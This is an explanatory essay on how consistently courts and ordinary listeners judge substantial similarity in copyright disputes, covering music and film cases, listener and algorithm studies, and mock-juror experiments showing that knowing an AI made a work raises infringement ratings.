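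*Gray v. Hudson* had the opposite outcome. The rapper Marcus Gray claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" had taken a short repeating figure from his song "Joyful Noise". The trial judge, Christina Snyder, let the case go to a jury, which found infringement in 2019 and awarded about $2.8 million. Snyder overturned the verdict the next year, ruling that the figure combined common musical building blocks in a way too ordinary to protect. All three appeal judges agreed with her in 2022.

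In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, a jury cleared the defendants in 2016. It found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit, but that "Stairway to Heaven" was not substantially similar to it. Three appeal judges ordered a new trial in 2018, partly because nobody had told the jurors that an original arrangement of unprotected elements can itself be protected. In 2020, a larger panel of eleven judges reheard the appeal and restored the verdict.

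| Adjudicator | "Blurred Lines" | "Dark Horse" | "Stairway to Heaven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, before trial | Sent it to a jury | Sent it to a jury | Sent it to a jury |
| Jury | Infringement | Infringement | No infringement |
| Trial judge, after the verdict | Kept the finding against Thicke and Williams | Overturned the verdict | Left the verdict in place |
| Three appeal judges | Upheld the verdict, 2–1 | Agreed with the trial judge | Ordered a new trial |
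| Eleven appeal judges | No rehearing | No rehearing | Upheld the verdict |

The table makes the courts look more erratic than they were, because the adjudicators in each column answered different questions. The "Dark Horse" jurors decided whether two songs were substantially similar, whereas Snyder decided whether the law allowed a reasonable jury to find that they were. The judges who ordered a new trial over "Stairway to Heaven" objected to the jury instructions, not to the jurors' opinion of the music. "Dark Horse" comes closest to a real disagreement about the songs, but even that was largely about what copyright protects. Thicke and Williams might also have done better if their lawyers had made the same request in time, as Perry's lawyers did.

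### The Top Gun article

For books and films, judges who apply the extrinsic test compare plot, theme, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. Plot and sequence of events overlap, since a plot is the series of events through which an author develops a theme. Judges can check dialogue line by line, but two people could easily describe the mood of the same film differently. The factors also have no set weights, so a judge has to decide how much a shared setting counts against a different plot.

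A dispute over *Top Gun: Maverick* shows how judges use it. The journalist Ehud Yonay described the US Navy's school for fighter pilots in "Top Guns", an 11-page article in *California* magazine in 1983. Paramount bought the rights and released *Top Gun* in 1986. After Yonay died, his widow and son used a provision of the Copyright Act to take the rights back. Paramount released the sequel in 2022 without paying or crediting them, and they sued.

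The family claimed similarities in every category. Judge Miller (2026) rejected all of them for a unanimous panel in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* on January 2, 2026, the same day as the ruling in the tattoo case. The article follows two real trainees and often breaks off for history and technical description. The film tells a chronological story about an instructor who prepares younger pilots for a particular mission, which takes up about a quarter of the film. Both works mention that an F-14's wings can sweep back, but that is a fact about a real plane.

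Miller concluded that "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected". The family described the pilots in both works as confident, competitive and good-humoured, which the panel found too general to protect. The only dialogue in common was "fight's on", a phrase that real pilots use. Both works are set in San Diego because the school was there, and both alternate between flying and quiet scenes on the ground, as pilot training does.

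Much depended on the level of detail at which the judges compared the works. Both follow elite pilots through punishing training, but they share hardly a sentence. The panel thought the family could find similarities only by describing both works in very abstract terms, and it pointed out that Homer had already used the hero who overcomes obstacles. The panel was applying the distinction between idea and expression. Learned Hand said nobody could locate that boundary exactly, but these works were far enough apart that the three judges had no trouble agreeing.

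The family also argued that the film copied the article's selection and arrangement of material. Miller accepted that an original arrangement can be protected even when its parts are not, but said that a long list of shared parts doesn't amount to a shared arrangement. The trial judge had excluded the family's expert, a screenwriter who made no systematic attempt to filter out unprotected material, but had allowed Paramount's expert, a former instructor at the school, to testify that the article was factually accurate. Miller upheld both decisions and added that the screenwriter's report would not have changed the result.

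No jury considered the *Top Gun* case, and because the intrinsic test is reserved for jurors, the judges applied only the extrinsic one. In the tattoo case, the appeal judges upheld the verdict on the intrinsic test alone. The family in the *Top Gun* case complained to the Supreme Court that nobody had asked whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar as a whole. They also argued that other circuits use different tests, but Paramount called the differences "semantic". The court declined to hear the appeal on December 7, 2026, as Reuters reported in *U.S. Supreme Court turns away ‘Top Gun: Maverick’ copyright dispute* (2026).

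The case also shows a problem with counting opinions. The trial judge first refused to dismiss the suit and later granted summary judgment to Paramount, and the appeal judges agreed with the second ruling. Asay's rules would count the refusal to dismiss as a win for the family and the other two opinions as wins for Paramount, so the family would have a win rate of one in three in a case they lost completely. The trial judge didn't contradict himself, because the two motions raised different questions.

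### Why win rates reveal so little

Different outcomes in different cases are not evidence of inconsistency. "Blurred Lines" and "Stairway to Heaven" may have had different verdicts because the songs, the experts and the instructions differed. The law also changed in 2020, when the Ninth Circuit used its "Stairway" ruling to abandon a rule that let plaintiffs prove less similarity if they had strong evidence of access. Even a perfectly consistent court would have treated some disputes differently before and after that ruling.

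Cases that reach judgment are also an unusual selection. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that clear cases tend to settle. Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $150,000. If the plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 50%, the plaintiff expects to come away with $450,000 and the defendant expects to pay $650,000. Both would prefer to settle for $550,000. If the plaintiff's estimate is 80% and the defendant's is 40%, the plaintiff expects $650,000 from a trial but the defendant expects it to cost only $550,000, so no settlement suits them both. In general, they go to trial when

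plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > combined trial costs / amount at stake

In this example the gap has to exceed 30 percentage points. Two well-informed sides will seldom disagree that much about a clear case, but they are more likely to in a close one, where small errors of judgment can lead them to expect opposite outcomes. Priest and Klein showed that if both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial should move towards 50% as the parties' estimates get more accurate, even if most disputes favour one side.

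Asay notes that the nearly even results fit this prediction. The fit is loose because most of the opinions came before trial, when many disputes had yet to settle. The model also depends on both sides having equal stakes, but a film studio that expects many similar suits may refuse to settle even a weak one for fear of encouraging others. That could help explain why writers who sued over films won so rarely.

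A win rate near 50% is compatible with any amount of noise. Imagine three courts that each try 100 disputes, half leaning towards the plaintiff and half towards the defendant. In the first court, every jury would decide a given dispute the same way. In the second, 80% of juries would decide in the direction the dispute leans. In the third, juries effectively toss a coin.

| Juries that follow the lean of the dispute | Plaintiffs' expected win rate | Chance that two juries agree on one dispute | Kappa |
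|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The 68% is the chance that both juries follow the lean (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) plus the chance that neither does (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). Someone who saw only the win rates could not tell the three courts apart.

A lopsided win rate is slightly more informative. If judges drawn from the same pool side with the plaintiff 10% of the time, two of them deciding the same case separately would agree at least 82% of the time on average. Agreement would be as low as 82% only if every plaintiff had the same 10% chance of winning. Kappa would then be 0, because the judges would have no shared view about which plaintiffs deserved to win. So the low success rate of writers who sue over films doesn't show that judges can consistently pick out the strong claims.

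### Deciding the same case twice

Appeals produce a second decision on the same dispute, but the appeal judges know the first decision and often have to defer to it. Also, only the losing side has a reason to appeal. According to Copyright Evidence, Rogers found that plaintiffs in the Second and Ninth Circuits did much better on appeal than at trial, and attributed this to the lack of a clearly defined test in those circuits. The plaintiffs who appealed may also have had better cases than those who gave up.

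Dissents are slightly better evidence about consistency, since judges on one panel consider the same record. Asay's sample included some, but he didn't analyse them separately. Dissents alone wouldn't give a rate of disagreement, because judges who agree with the majority don't write them. The judges have also discussed the case with each other, so their votes aren't independent.

Judges in separate cases also influence one another. Nearly 98% of the opinions in Asay's sample cited an authority from outside their own circuit. In a dispute over the film *Inside Out*, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on ten unpublished rulings to show that the Ninth Circuit had repeatedly approved early dismissals. Following earlier decisions makes the law more predictable, but if ten judges agree because nine followed the first, their agreement is weak evidence that each would have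 reached the same answer alone.

To measure noise, researchers would need several adjudicators to decide the same dispute independently, with the same works, evidence and instructions. Two decisions per dispute would be enough to estimate how often adjudicators agree overall. With 100 randomly chosen disputes, the estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true rate. Estimating how adjudicators would split on one particular dispute would take many more decisions on that dispute. The sample should include clear cases that would normally settle, because litigated disputes alone would probably make adjudicators look less consistent than they are.

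Courts have no reason to retry a finished case just to see whether the result changes. Researchers have tested consistency on paper by giving federal judges identical sentencing cases, and they have asked groups of ordinary listeners to judge the same pairs of songs. An experiment with mock juries could also record each juror's vote before deliberation. Federal juries normally have to be unanimous, so a real verdict looks the same whether the jurors agreed at once or started out evenly split.

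## How ordinary listeners judged forty real music disputes

In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (2023), Yuan, Cronin and colleagues asked 51 people to judge pairs of works from 40 real disputes and compared their answers with the outcomes. The experiment comes close to having many people decide the same case independently.

### The disputes and the questions

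The disputes came from the Music Copyright Infringement Resource, Cronin's online archive, which held 301 cases in October 2021. Yuan and colleagues used every case in which substantial similarity played a major role, provided it had a final outcome and recordings of both works existed. They left out disputes about sampling, where a musician reuses part of a recording, and disputes mainly about whether copyright protected the borrowed material. Thirty cases were American, three Japanese, two British and two from mainland China, with one each from Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan. The outcomes date from 1915 to 2018. Defendants won 22 cases and lost 18.

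The participants judged only the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average. One group of 28 people heard the original recordings. The other 23 got two stripped-down versions in random order. One version was the melody alone, played on a computer piano with both tunes in the same key and at the same speed. The other was the lyrics as text, for the 34 disputes where both works had words.

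All participants read instructions that the legal scholar Lund had adapted from real jury instructions for an earlier experiment. The instructions told them to find infringement only if the songs were substantially similar in their original expression, meaning features that are not common in the genre or in music generally. The defendant also had to have copied either a substantial portion of that expression or a smaller but important part. For each pair, participants then rated the similarity on a five-point scale from "not at all similar" to "extremely similar" and answered yes or no to whether the second work infringed the copyright of the first.

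### A lean towards "no"

On average, participants matched the outcome 57.9% of the time when they heard the recordings, 57.5% when they heard only the melodies, and 51.5% when they read only the lyrics. Someone who answered "no" to all 40 disputes without listening would have scored 55%. Yuan and colleagues had expected the melody-only version to do best, because courts have traditionally given melody the most weight, but it did no better than the recordings. People with musical experience did about as well as the others, though only 11 of the 51 had more than two years of it.

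Participants leaned towards "no infringement", so they matched the court more often when the defendant had won. Some of their disagreement with the courts may therefore come from a higher threshold for finding infringement, rather than from hearing the songs differently.

The lean may depend on what else people hear. The same group's 2020 pilot, Yuan, Oishi and colleagues' *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, covered 17 disputes and had 20 participants. Its published results imply that participants who heard the recordings said "infringement" about half the time, close to the rate in the courts, which found infringement in 9 of the 17 disputes. The pilot also included pairs of unrelated songs, which may have made the disputed pairs seem more alike by comparison.

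### How a cutoff produced 83%

If listeners mainly have the wrong threshold, their similarity ratings may still be informative. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a score separates two groups at every cutoff.

In an invented example of six disputes, courts found infringement in the three that listeners rated 4.2, 3.6 and 2.8 on average, and no infringement in the three rated 3.1, 2.2 and 1.7. A cutoff turns these ratings into verdicts by counting every dispute rated at or above it as infringement.

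| Cutoff | Infringing disputes caught | False alarms | Verdicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 3.0 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The ROC curve plots the second column against the third. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen infringing dispute has a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-infringing one. Here the infringing dispute has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.89. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Listeners who set their threshold far too high can still have a large area if they rank the disputes in roughly the right order.

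In the real data, the area under the curve was above 0.7 for both the recordings and the melodies, but the lyrics predicted outcomes no better than chance. Average similarity ratings predicted outcomes better than yes-or-no answers did, which is consistent with the threshold being part of the problem.

Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract a maximum accuracy of 83% for participants who heard the recordings. They don't explain the calculation in the text, but the figure corresponds to 33 of the 40 disputes, and one chart marks the best cutoff for the recordings' average ratings. The 83% therefore seems to be the accuracy of a rule that averages 28 people's ratings and applies whichever cutoff best fits the courts' decisions. Averaging cancels some of the variation between people, and the cutoff corrects for differences between their threshold and the courts'. The 57.9% figure is how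 often a typical person agreed with the court.

Choosing the cutoff on the same 40 disputes used to measure accuracy inflates the result. In the invented example, cutoffs of 3.5 and 2.5 both match five verdicts out of six, but either might do worse on six new disputes. It would be fairer to choose the cutoff on one set of disputes and measure accuracy on another. Yuan and colleagues did something close to this for their best algorithm, which matched 75% of outcomes with its own best cutoff. With cutoffs from two earlier studies, it matched 68% and 70%, even though those studies had used some of the same disputes. They reported no such check for the listeners, whose 83% accuracy would probably also fall with a cutoff chosen on other disputes.

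Tuning the cutoff for only one side can reverse a comparison between algorithms and listeners. In the pilot, two algorithms each matched 71% of outcomes, while people who heard the recordings matched 58%. But only the algorithms had a chosen cutoff, which the pilot paper says "probably" overfitted them to the data. In 2023 both sides had a chosen cutoff, and listeners matched 33 outcomes to the algorithms' 30. A difference of three disputes is too small to show that listeners predict courts better.

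### Matching melodies note by note

The best algorithm in the 2023 study was percent melodic identity. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted it from a method that geneticists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. It puts two melodies in the same key and ignores rhythm by treating every note as equally long. It then lines the notes up, leaving gaps where one tune has an extra note, and counts the positions where the notes are identical:

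percent melodic identity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

Suppose one tune has eight notes and a later one has six:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tune | C | D | E | G | A | G | E | C |
| Newer tune | C | D | E | – | A | G | F | – |
| Identical? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Five notes match and the average length is seven notes, so the score is 100 × 5/7 = 71%. Without the gap at position 4, only the first three notes would match and the score would be 43%.

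At the best cutoff for the 40 disputes, 44.6%, the algorithm flagged 14 of the 18 infringing disputes and cleared 16 of the other 22, for a kappa of 0.5 with the courts. Its scores correlated strongly with listeners' similarity ratings when listeners heard only the melodies (0.77) and less when they heard the recordings (0.41). A second algorithm, Musly, which compares the overall sound of recordings, matched 68% of outcomes, but its scores had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings.

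In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* (2023), Brian McBrearty, a musicologist who testifies in copyright cases, objects to leaving out rhythm and harmony. The disputed phrase in "Got to Give It Up" opens the song over its stable home chord, while the phrase in "Blurred Lines" builds tension before the chorus. McBrearty argues that even identical notes mean something different in these two settings. The two phrases score a 45% match, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that about a fifth of random pairs of melodies from the same scales would match at least as well.

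The algorithm also depends on human judgment, because someone has to decide which notes make up the melody. For the pilot, the researchers corrected several transcriptions from earlier work. After the corrections, five of the algorithm's decisions changed, three from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

Other tests have produced similar or higher scores. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) compared several melody algorithms with court rulings. Their best one matched 18 of 20 decisions by comparing the steps between successive notes, weighted using a database of 14,063 pop songs. Savage and colleagues' simpler method matched 16 of the same 20. In *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided melodies into word-like chunks and gave some chunks, such as rare ones, more weight. Their method matched 79% of outcomes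 in 39 of the 40 disputes and 94% in the pilot's 17. However, they used different settings for the two sets and again picked the cutoff with the highest accuracy. They also found that the method tracked listeners' ratings better than it tracked court rulings, but they had ratings for only some of their 108 cases.

### How much the listeners disagreed with each other

Participants' scores varied much less from person to person than from dispute to dispute. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the variation comes from the disputes, not from differences in how people perceive similarity.

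The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each person's score averages over many disputes. Two listeners could each match the court in 23 of 40 disputes and still give opposite answers in 34 of them, if they matched it in mostly different disputes. There would then be much pattern noise that couldn't be seen from their identical scores. The narrow spread does show that nobody was much better than the rest at predicting courts.

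In 9 of the pilot's 17 disputes, between 40% and 60% of the people who heard the recordings agreed with the court, so listeners were split almost evenly. Two participants picked at random would have given the same verdict about 53% of the time, a kappa of only about 0.06.

The pilot also paired each defendant's work with a randomly chosen plaintiff's work from another dispute. Participants were almost always right that these random pairs did not infringe, but they matched the court on only 50 to 60% of the disputed pairs. The random pairs are a limited test because the right answer was always "no", but the results make it unlikely that participants were guessing or not listening.

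Listeners disagreed even about a nearly perfect copy. In *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, a Japanese dispute, the two choruses have exactly the same sequence of notes. Five of the pilot's 20 participants said "no infringement" after hearing the recordings, and three did after hearing only the melodies. No court decided the dispute. The defendant's publisher admitted infringement and dismissed the songwriter, which the researchers recorded as a finding of infringement.

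### When the answer key is in doubt

The participants were a poor stand-in for an American jury. All but three were native Chinese speakers, while most of the songs were in English. The instructions required them to tell which features are common in a genre, which may be hard for someone who hasn't heard much American pop. They also heard only short excerpts, so they could not judge whether a passage was a substantial portion of the whole song. They had no expert testimony or evidence about whether the defendant had heard the older work, and they didn't discuss the songs with anyone.

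The missing evidence affects which answers count as mistakes. In *Repp v. Webber*, the court cleared Andrew Lloyd Webber because he was extremely unlikely to have known the other song. The pilot's participants rated the two melodies 4.35 out of 5 for similarity, the same as the identical choruses in the Japanese dispute, and 13 of the 20 judged it infringement. The study counts those 13 answers as wrong, although the participants may have heard the resemblance correctly.

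The opposite happened with George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". A judge found that Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and more than half the notes match. In the 2023 study, people who heard the recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5 on average. Both verdicts may be reasonable, because the melodies are similar but the recordings sound quite different.

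The court itself may sometimes be wrong. Yuan and colleagues use "Blurred Lines" as their example of an unreliable verdict. McBrearty thinks the verdict was plainly mistaken and would count any person or algorithm that disagreed with it as correct. But that would replace the jury's judgment with McBrearty's, and other musicologists have taken the opposite side.

"Accuracy" in these studies therefore means agreement with the recorded outcome. If courts had decided 8 of the 40 disputes wrongly, a flawless listener would score 80%. A method that scored 83% would have to agree with the courts on at least one of those wrong decisions.

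Yuan and colleagues call their reliance on past verdicts a crucial limitation. They suspect it helps explain the low scores, because disputes that reach a verdict are often the most ambiguous. They suggest using cover songs instead, or songs altered by known amounts. In the pilot, they also proposed using listeners' judgments as ground truth for disputes that settle out of court. But with a kappa of 0.06, two panels of such listeners would often disagree.

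Asking about similarity alone may produce more consistent answers. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) played a reference clip and two others to 83 people, most of them experienced musicians. For each of several features, such as melody or rhythm, participants said which clip matched the reference better, or that neither did. Agreement on melody (measured by kappa) was about 0.60, but it was close to chance on one batch of AI-generated clips. The participants' expertise and the choice of strongly matching clips may explain part of the improvement. The researchers avoided the word "plagiarism" and warned that similarity is not the same as infringement.

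Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, plan to alter songs by known amounts, as Yuan and colleagues recommend. They will write five short piano pieces, change the melody, rhythm and chords by up to 100%, and ask listeners whether each version plagiarises the original. This could show how much a piece must change before most listeners stop calling it plagiarism. Someone would still have to decide whether the legal threshold should sit at that point.

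## How information that should not count changes similarity judgments

When researchers score listeners against court verdicts, any doubt about the courts carries over to the scores. An experimenter can avoid this by testing for bias without verdicts, showing two groups the same works, changing one fact that the standard tells adjudicators to ignore, and checking whether the groups' judgments differ.

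### Bias without an answer key

Suppose 400 people compare the same two drawings. A coin toss decides whether each person hears that the second artist is rich or poor. Of the people who hear "poor", 40% find infringement, compared with 55% of those who hear "rich". Copyright law treats rich and poor artists alike, so the correct verdict must be the same for both groups, and the experimenter doesn't need to know what it is. With "infringement" counted as 1 and "no infringement" as 0, the biases are:

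| If the correct verdict is | Bias of those who heard "poor" | Bias of those who heard "rich" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infringement (0) | +0.40 | +0.55 | 0.15 |
| Infringement (1) | −0.60 | −0.45 | 0.15 |

The gap is the same in both rows because the correct verdict cancels out in the subtraction. The coin toss makes the groups alike on average in taste and severity. With about 200 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

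The experiment measures the difference between the two groups' biases, not the size of either bias. If the second drawing infringes, the people who heard "rich" were closer to the truth, though for a bad reason. Any mistake that both groups make, such as giving credit for stock elements, cancels out. But the method still works when the standard permits either verdict, because an artist's wealth shouldn't decide which one people choose.

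### The same tunes, performed differently

A recorded song usually has two copyrights. One protects the composition, which includes the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics. The other protects the recording, including the performers' choices of tempo, key and instruments. In a dispute over the composition, jurors should ignore those choices. But few jurors can read sheet music, so courts often play them recordings.

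In 2011, the legal scholar Jamie Lund, whose jury instructions Yuan and colleagues later borrowed, tested whether listeners can ignore how a song is performed. Lund used two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. Some participants heard both songs in a pair played in the same style, tempo and key, on the same instruments. Others heard the same two compositions played in different styles, tempos and keys, on different instruments.

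According to a review on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, 86% of the people who heard matching performances of one pair of songs thought the songs were substantially similar, while 85% of those who heard contrasting performances thought the songs were not. Whichever verdict is correct, at least 85% of one group got it wrong. The review doesn't include the number of participants, but even with 20 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 71 percentage points.

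The effect was smaller for the other pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", which a real jury had found similar. Lund's project page, *Music Copyright Project*, suggests that performance matters less when two compositions are nearly identical. The Jotwell reviewer adds that the order in which people heard the songs could also explain the difference, and two pairs are too few to decide between these explanations. If the project page is right, lawyers have the most to gain from choosing a performance that helps their side in borderline cases, where the verdict was already hardest to predict.

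Lund changed what people heard, so the participants may have been unable to pick out the underlying composition, which could explain the result even if they had no opinion about the songwriters. Other researchers have left the works unchanged and varied only what they told people about how the works were made.

### Copying and effort

In the first study in *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014), 152 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. All of them read instructions to base their answers entirely on comparing the works. Some also read that the second artist had not known about the first work, and the rest read that the artist had copied it.

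People who thought the second artist had worked independently gave an average rating of 4.28, while those who thought the artist had copied gave 4.61. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time (p = 0.009). Ratings rose for seven of the eight pairs, but only two pairs, both of rugs, showed a clear difference when tested separately. The rating for one rug pair rose from 3.51 to 4.20, while the rating for a pair labelled "American Gothic" hardly changed. Without the two rug pairs, the evidence for any effect was weak (p = 0.068).

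A real jury normally considers substantial similarity only after accepting that the defendant copied, so real jurors resemble the people who read about copying. Balganesh and colleagues conclude that this order of questions favours plaintiffs. The order doesn't decide every case, since the jurors in the Miles Davis dispute knew that Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph and still found the tattoo not substantially similar.

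In the second study, all 352 participants knew that one photograph was a copy of the other, and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. They each rated the same pair for similarity from 1 to 10. Some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others read that it had taken about ten minutes. The average rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group (p = 0.030).

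Participants rated similarity but didn't give verdicts, so the effect on verdicts depends on where people set the threshold for infringement. If everyone treated a rating of 6 or more as infringement, the share of infringement verdicts would rise from 74% to 83% with the extra effort. If they required a 9, it would rise from 20% to 29%.

Another 141 people read either that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60% since the copy appeared, or that sales had not changed. The two groups' ratings did not differ. After seeing this result, the researchers stopped testing the effect of sales and used the savings to recruit more people for the test of effort. Deciding how many people to recruit after looking at results makes a false positive more likely, so the evidence on effort is weaker than p = 0.030 suggests. The sales comparison was also so small that it could easily have missed an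 effect as large as the one found for effort.

### A human designer or an AI system

In *AI Artists on the Stand* (*UC Irvine Law Review*, 2025), Avery and Schuster tested whether it matters that an AI made the second work. In July 2023 they asked 397 US residents to read about a company that wanted advertising images in the style of Jessica Cassatt, a fictional painter. In one version the company hired a freelance designer, and in the other it used an AI art generator. Each drew on a broad knowledge of art, including Cassatt's paintings, and produced ten images. The company used one of them in its advertisements, and Cassatt sued.

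Participants saw the painting and the advertisement side by side. To make sure the result didn't depend on one picture, the researchers swapped the two images' roles for some participants and used a different pair for others. The instructions explained that copyright does not protect style. Participants then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

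| Statement | Average, human designer | Average, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| As the original artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| It was ethical to create the new image | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Using it in the campaign was fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |

The gap in similarity ratings was 12% of the scale, about twice as large as the gaps in Balganesh and colleagues' two studies, although the questions were different. The two groups' ratings still overlapped so much that if we picked one person from each group at random, the person who thought an AI had made the image would give the higher rating only about 60% of the time. Participants also awarded higher damages against the company that used AI ($7,719 compared with $5,931), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

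In October 2023, Avery and Schuster repeated the experiment with 204 new participants, replacing the large company with a small business. Average agreement that the works were substantially similar was 2.29 for the human designer and 2.92 for the AI. Average agreement that there was infringement was 1.95 for the human and 2.77 for the AI. Both groups averaged below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned towards "no", whereas in July the AI group had leaned slightly towards "yes". The researchers reported how strongly participants agreed, not yes-or-no verdicts, so the results don't show how many verdicts would change.

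Neither experiment included a group that knew nothing about who had made the image. Suspicion of AI may have raised the ratings, or sympathy for a freelance designer may have lowered them.

The similarly named *The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024) is a separate study by other researchers, who simulated a lawsuit over visual works. Participants were significantly more likely to find infringement, and less likely to find fair use, when they thought an AI had made the defendant's work. Two teams have thus found the same pattern with different materials. Lee and Moshirnia announced in a 2024 post, *Art Appreciation Testing Instrument*, on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, that the paper would appear in the *Michigan State Law Review*.

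The pattern extends beyond copyright. Avery and Schuster (2025), in *When Machines Invent*, found that mock jurors were more likely to find patent infringement when an AI had designed the product. Avery, Schuster and the law professor Hrdy also ran an experiment on trade secrets. According to Rutgers, 73.3% of participants held a company liable when it used AI to extract secrets from a competitor's website, compared with 60.3% when a team of workers extracted them by hand.

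### Attention and free-riding

Balganesh and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. One is that people who hear that an artist copied may look for likenesses and pass over differences. This fits their first study, in which nobody mentioned lawsuits or penalties. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia later designed an experiment to test the related idea that people find substantial similarity more often after someone points out the alleged likenesses, as a plaintiff's lawyer would.

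The other explanation is a moral reaction to free-riding. People may dislike seeing someone profit from another person's work, and that dislike may affect how similar they judge the works to be. This explanation fits the second study better, because all the participants already knew about the copying and there is no obvious reason why two months of preparation would draw more attention to likenesses than ten minutes. Participants may have felt that hard work gives the photographer stronger rights, or that copying the product of hard work is worse.

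Avery and Schuster expected a similar reaction to AI because using it can look like a way to avoid work. They point to *Roth*, the greeting card case, in which the court noted that the defendant employed no writers or artists. Their participants thought the AI image had taken less effort and was less ethical and less fair. But the experiment can't show that these opinions caused the stricter judgments. People who had already decided that a company infringed might call its conduct unfair for that reason.

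Participants in the July experiment also rated how much the images resembled each other, which helps separate the two explanations. People who thought an AI had made the advertisement gave an average rating of 4.10, and people who thought a designer had made it gave 3.81. That gap is less than half the size of the gap on substantial similarity and could be due to chance. In the University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025), Avery says of the effect, "It's as if our vision has changed." The ratings fit better with a change in how much resemblance people would tolerate, although they don't rule out a small change in what people saw. Avery accepts that the cause is still unclear.

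### Whether the facts were really irrelevant

These experiments reveal bias only if the standard excludes the fact they varied. Balganesh had argued earlier that courts should treat similarity as a stand-in for the wrongfulness of the defendant's conduct. *Arnstein* gives this some support, since the court asked whether Porter had "wrongfully appropriated" something that belonged to Arnstein. If wrongfulness is the question, copying is plainly relevant, and taking two months of someone's work may be worse than taking ten minutes of it. Reading about the effort would then have made participants better informed rather than biased.

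The Supreme Court's ruling in *Feist* counts against this in the case of effort, because the court refused to treat copyright as a reward for hard work. Participants also read that they must compare only the works, so they departed from the standard they were given, even if a better standard would have included more. Balganesh and colleagues leave open whether the law should try harder to exclude these considerations or accept them. Accepting them openly would at least let a defendant respond to the accusation of free-riding.

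It is harder to argue that AI authorship is relevant. The company made the same request in both versions, and anyone may imitate a style. Objections that critics could raise to training AI on artists' work without permission would apply equally to an advertisement that looked nothing like Cassatt's painting. The relevance of AI authorship is less clear for the question about infringement than for the one about similarity, because infringement also requires actual copying. Participants could reasonably have suspected that an AI was more likely than a designer to reproduce a painting it had processed.

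In trade secret cases, jurors decide whether the defendant used improper means, and courts tell them to consider commercial morality and whether the owner could have foreseen and prevented the intrusion. An owner may be able to guard against a team of workers but not against an automated system, so some of the 13-point gap may reflect jurors applying the standard correctly. Nikhil Pradhan, a lawyer quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, also doubted that researchers can separate a reaction to AI so neatly from a wider anxiety about automation.

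### When annotators know that an AI wrote it

Annotators in an AI evaluation usually know that they are judging an AI's output. That knowledge should not affect their judgment of whether an answer contains usable instructions for making a poison, but they need it to judge whether a chatbot misled someone into thinking it was human.

Where authorship is irrelevant, the copyright results suggest that labels from informed annotators may overstate the harm. Hiring more annotators would not correct this. In the July experiment, people who thought an AI had made the image rated infringement 0.85 points higher on average than people who thought a designer had, and individual ratings in the AI group had a standard deviation of 2.08. If we take the designer group's average as the reference, the expected error of a panel that knows about the AI is:

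| Adjudicators in the panel | Bias² | Noise² of the panel's average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 5.05 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Averaging across a panel reduces the noise but not the bias, because everyone on the panel has the same information and, on average, leans the same way. Bias's share of the error therefore rises from about 14% with one adjudicator to about 94% with 100. Kappa would not reveal the bias either, since it only measures agreement among these adjudicators.

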